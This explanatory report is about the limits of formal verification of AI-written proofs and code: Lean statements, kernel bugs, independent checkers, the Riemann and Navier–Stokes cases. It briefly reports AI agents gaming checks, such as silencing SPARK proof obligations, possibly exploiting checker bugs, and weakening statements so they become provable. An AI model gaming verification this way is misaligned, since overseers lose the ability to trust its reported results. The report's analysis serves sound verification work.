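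Keles thinks that proofs about compiled programs solve only a small part of the problem, because the models of the processor and Linux still need separate validation. Suppose the Linux model assumed that a request to read 1,000 bytes always returns all 1,000 if the file is long enough. Real Linux can return fewer, so a program that ignored this possibility could have a valid no-crash proof and still crash.

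If a computer can execute the model, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running it and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This would catch some differences, but like any test it can't show that there are none.

Anthropic does not claim that its proofs avoid these limits. Keles, who otherwise criticizes how people use the word "verified", credits the announcement with stating both the limitations and what the proofs assume.

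### How the claim grew in the headlines

Many people will know the project only from a headline, such as *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) on the software site DevOps.com or *Claude da Anthropic gera 180 milhões de linhas de prova* (Rockweew, 2026) on the Brazilian site TecStudio. The table compares these headlines with two other short descriptions, starting with the most precise.

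| Source | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, headline | "No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points" | The size limit and the model of the computer, both in the line below |
| Anthropic, summary | "security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries" | Which properties, and the restriction to entry points |
| Smith, headline | "Verify 123 Open Source Libraries" | Any mention of a property |
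| Rockweew, headline (translated) | "to guarantee secure code automatically" | Any limit at all |

EconoTimes published its headline, the most precise one, on October 24, a day after the two broadest, so the claim didn't simply get broader with each retelling. The summary line of Smith's article is also more carefully worded than its headline and repeats Anthropic's phrase about security properties.

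Some of the broad language comes from Anthropic itself, which writes in its introduction that we need ways to prove that code is "free of bugs" and that formal verification could provide this guarantee. The 239 theorems establish much less. A developer who read that someone had "verified" libexpat might reasonably stop isolating it from the rest of a program, or assume that it reads every XML file correctly. The no-crash proofs don't support that assumption, so it would be an unearned guarantee even if libexpat had no remaining bugs.

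Keles wants people to name the properties that someone has proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified". In his post, he writes that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project, but the figure in the other reports is 180 million. The billion may include proof attempts that Claude discarded, or it may be a mistake.

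## Lean proofs attached to AI-written mathematics

Mathematicians meet the same vague use of "verified" when an announcement says that Lean has checked the proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by its models. The models worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Benjamin Friedman's essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Around 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, all without Lean code, over a sign error.

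Models sometimes write convincing proofs of false theorems, so Lean code is valuable evidence. But the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that readers of AI-written Lean code should answer four questions before they rely on it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) names the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as the author of the questions, which are roughly these:

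1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

When Buzzard wrote the post in November, nobody had answered all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers. He had no reason to think any would fail.

### What the Lean code states

Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof, and a wrong statement can compile. Buzzard's example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

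People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. For example, an AI system formalised a claim about 3^x = 5 and declared x a natural number, which made the claim provable.

The Lean code can also state a different theorem from the paper's main one. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI supplied some Lean code with each paper but never said that the code stated the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete.

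One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement, but the Lean code doesn't establish the full conjecture, which still depends on the written proof. The code therefore doesn't justify a claim that Lean has checked the full conjecture.

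Smaller projects make similar mistakes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Six proof checkers accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

### Thousands of lines of definitions

A short theorem can depend on many definitions. If they are all in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, experts have already reviewed them. Otherwise, someone has to read the new ones to know what the theorem means. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

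The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, is a harder case. It is the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. To state the theorem in Lean, someone has to define every family and every exception.

The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 2026. The file containing the theorem statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning, but reading them at one minute per line would still take more than 90 hours. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

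Lean's website says people own Tau Ceti's roadmaps and AI reviews the mathematics against published criteria. Tau Ceti says it isn't trying to curate mathematical knowledge the way Mathlib does.

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would be false and couldn't be proved. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad. Such a definition could let extra groups onto the list, which would make the theorem easier to prove unless the theorem also includes the claim that every group on the list is simple.

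Errors in AI-written statements can be widespread. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe Meta's claim in spring 2026 to have translated 26 textbooks into about 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Meta reported formalising 56% of one book's target statements, but a Lean user who went through them said none was accurate. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by asking other AI models.

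### Compiling the code and comparing the theorem

Compiling a large proof can take unusual hardware. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He tried to compile it in a sandbox, because unknown code could delete his files, but his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

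The third question is necessary because Lean files can define their own notation, so the theorem a person reads may differ from the one in the compiled code. A tool called comparator addresses this. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate "challenge" file that imports only trusted libraries and has a placeholder instead of a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement.

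The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends using comparator to check any proof that might be malicious, and it includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. It also warns that Lean can't determine whether a statement is the one its author intended.

### The kernel and the false disproof of Collatz

Most of Lean's software helps people and models write proofs. Mistakes in this software pose little danger because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks every finished proof.

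In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains how Lean's kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar published on July 25. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Kumar's proof contained no "sorry", Lean's word for a missing proof.

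Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "false". The developers posted a fix within an hour of this report. The bug involved type definitions nested inside other type definitions. The kernel rewrites these in a simpler form, and in doing so it dropped some parameters before checking them. De Moura stresses that this was a programming error and that Lean's underlying logic was sound.

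Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda checked the part that the kernel skipped, but the week-old version in use had an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof had to exploit two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both checkers. A third checker, lean4lean, had the kernel's flaw because its author had ported that part of the kernel's code. A second checker gives less protection if it copies code from the first.

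*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) is more sceptical of second checkers. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, compares one to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when you need it. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, reports such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs, so these cases don't show that a second checker has ever stopped a false theorem that people believed.

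Lean's developers have since added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists four that come with Lean alongside the official kernel.

| Checker | How it relates to the others | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Independent program in Rust | Programming errors |
| lean4lean | Closely follows the official kernel | Errors it shares with the kernel, until its own proof is complete |
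| con-leche | Has a proof that it never accepts a false statement | Bugs in Lean's compiler and supporting code |
| con-ron | Rust version of con-leche, with a proof that it follows the same method | Bugs in Rust's compiler and supporting code |

Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked it, so con-leche isn't a completely independent foundation. Using con-leche and con-ron together still greatly reduces the risk, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in both compilers.

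In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that some people feared AI agents would exploit a kernel bug to avoid writing a real proof, but that he has not seen an agent do this unless someone told it to. The agents that silenced proof obligations in SPARK used features that the language openly provides, which takes much less ingenuity than exploiting a kernel bug.

Faults outside the kernel can also mislead a reader. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean's editor marks with the blue checks that normally indicate success. A bug in how Lean handles text caused this and affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1.

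### How the community checked the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. It has 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct and answered all four of Buzzard's questions.

| Question | What the community did |
|---|---|
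| Does Lean state the right theorem? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had carefully reviewed |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two tools compared it with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it |

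The first answer was easy because the statement fits on one line. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The definition was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so Alpöge couldn't adapt it to suit the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also ruled out a later change to the definition by confirming that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. Nanoda checked the 62-gigabyte exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche checked it in just over three minutes on 64.

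Sutherland compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, which still has the bug that Ilunga describes, so blue check marks alone would not have been enough to confirm the proof. The community's checkers read an exported copy of the proof, which contains no code that could run and interfere with them.

Claude helped Alpöge with the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. This would be a concern if the result depended on con-leche alone, but nanoda and the official kernel have other authors, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks from the published files.

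KIberblick pointed out on November 22 that nobody had yet understood the proof. A week before the Riemann announcement, Friedman wrote that he believes results Lean has verified, but that this is basically an appeal to authority because he hasn't convinced himself of them. For the Riemann hypothesis, that authority can at least be challenged, because if even one checker rejected the proof, that would be public evidence of a problem.

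### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A model that translates a written proof into Lean usually keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that this procedure never tests whether the code follows the written argument. If the written proof is wrong, Lean will reject a faithful translation, which pushes the model toward a different proof.

In their simplest example, the theorem says that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof uses the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. They asked ChatGPT to put this proof into Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

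The main case is OpenAI's September 2026 proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the speed becomes infinite at some point. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) notes that OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof together, and that the Lean verification took 17 hours.

One lemma in the paper concerns an operation N⁻¹, which recovers a function from its rate of change in a fixed direction. The paper and the closest Lean theorem give different bounds:

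paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and C and K don't depend on F. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires one more derivative to be bounded.

The paper's proof and the Lean proof both write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k, but they use different numbers of extra derivatives. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the waves' amplitudes shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives of the result multiplies the amplitudes by up to |k|^m, and applying N⁻¹ multiplies them by roughly another |k|, so they still shrink like |k|⁻³. In two dimensions, the sum is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses five and gets |k|⁻⁴, which also works. The paper's bound therefore seems correct, though it doesn't match the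 Lean proof's.

In a second example, OpenAI uses an estimate to show that two solutions are the same. The Lean version has an extra term and reaches its bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

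That conclusion is reasonable, but the examples don't fully support their suggestion that Lean verification may offer "no confidence" in the written argument. A paper whose main theorem is certainly true, and whose lemmas mostly have close counterparts in Lean, is more credible than one without any Lean code. A search in December 2026 found no published reply from OpenAI. The company describes its repository's contents as formalisations of the "results" in the paper, which doesn't clearly mean that the code follows every argument.

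They also prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest element returns 0 when there is none, so the translated definition compiles and later theorems treat n as 0. With more complicated equations, deciding whether n exists can be harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This limit applies to programs that must handle every possible text, so it doesn't rule out checking a particular paper.

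Even a faithful statement can miss the question people care about. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof uses a contrived external force to make the fluid blow up. The official prize problem, written in 2000, explicitly allows such a force, so the theorem meets the specification. But most experts want to know what happens without a force. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case, which remains open.

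### A formula with contradictory hypotheses

Formalised mathematics can also contain contradictory assumptions, like those in the election protocol. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found such a case while translating a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. The Lean version of a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals assumed that a list of these zeros was complete and in a certain order, but the two assumptions couldn't both hold. One model had translated the Lean statement back into English, and another had judged it faithful. The contradiction emerged only when someone reviewed the proof.

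This case led Mei and Douglas to build an automatic vacuity check. It replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the original proof. If Lean still accepts the proof, the proof doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. The check can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use. It also won't detect a theorem that is merely weaker than intended, as with the Dafny programs that verify without a useful postcondition.

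They combine this check with model judges and a numerical test that compares the two sides of a formula at sample points. The table compares the combination with a single judgment by GPT-5.5.

| Statements | Wrong among those accepted, combination | Wrong among those accepted, GPT-5.5 | Correct ones flagged, combination | Correct ones flagged, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
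| Graduate problems | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combination misses fewer errors but flags many more correct statements, which a person has to review. Mei and Douglas chose this balance deliberately. The first row may overstate how well their method works, because some of the wrong statements imitate errors from their own project. The figures also don't show how much the vacuity check contributes.

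### From theorems to security claims

Cook expects formal proofs to spread to security, for example to show that a set of security policies is consistent and achieves its purpose "given certain assumptions". He considers such proofs easier than proofs of research mathematics. He may be right, but the theorems are often no easier to state. A theorem about a company's access rules has to define who the attacker is, what the attacker can see and what counts as a leak, and no library will have experts' definitions of all of these. Such a theorem is more like the classification of finite simple groups, which takes many definitions to state, than the Riemann hypothesis, which takes few.

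A security proof for a new program is also weaker evidence that the definitions are right than a proof of the classification is. Mathematicians already accepted the classification, and many wrong definitions would have made it false. Nobody knows beforehand whether a new program is secure, so a proof might succeed because the program is safe or because the definition of an attacker is too weak.

Shared definitions could reduce this work. Lean's website mentions Bob DyLean, an open-source framework for analysing cryptographic protocols symbolically. But symbolic analysis usually treats encryption as unbreakable, so a symbolic proof would not cover a flaw in the encryption or a leak through its running time.

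A mismatch like the one in the Navier–Stokes paper could matter more in a privacy proof, where users rely on the exact numbers. Suppose a paper states a privacy loss of ε = 1, but its Lean theorem proves only ε = 1.25. Both bounds could be true, but Lean has checked only ε = 1.25, so a privacy accountant that uses ε = 1 would depend on the written proof.

Contradictory assumptions are a risk for security policies too. If a policy is modeled with the assumptions that every administrator logs in with a hardware key and that one administrator has no key, Lean would accept a proof that no outsider can read the payroll, or that every outsider can.
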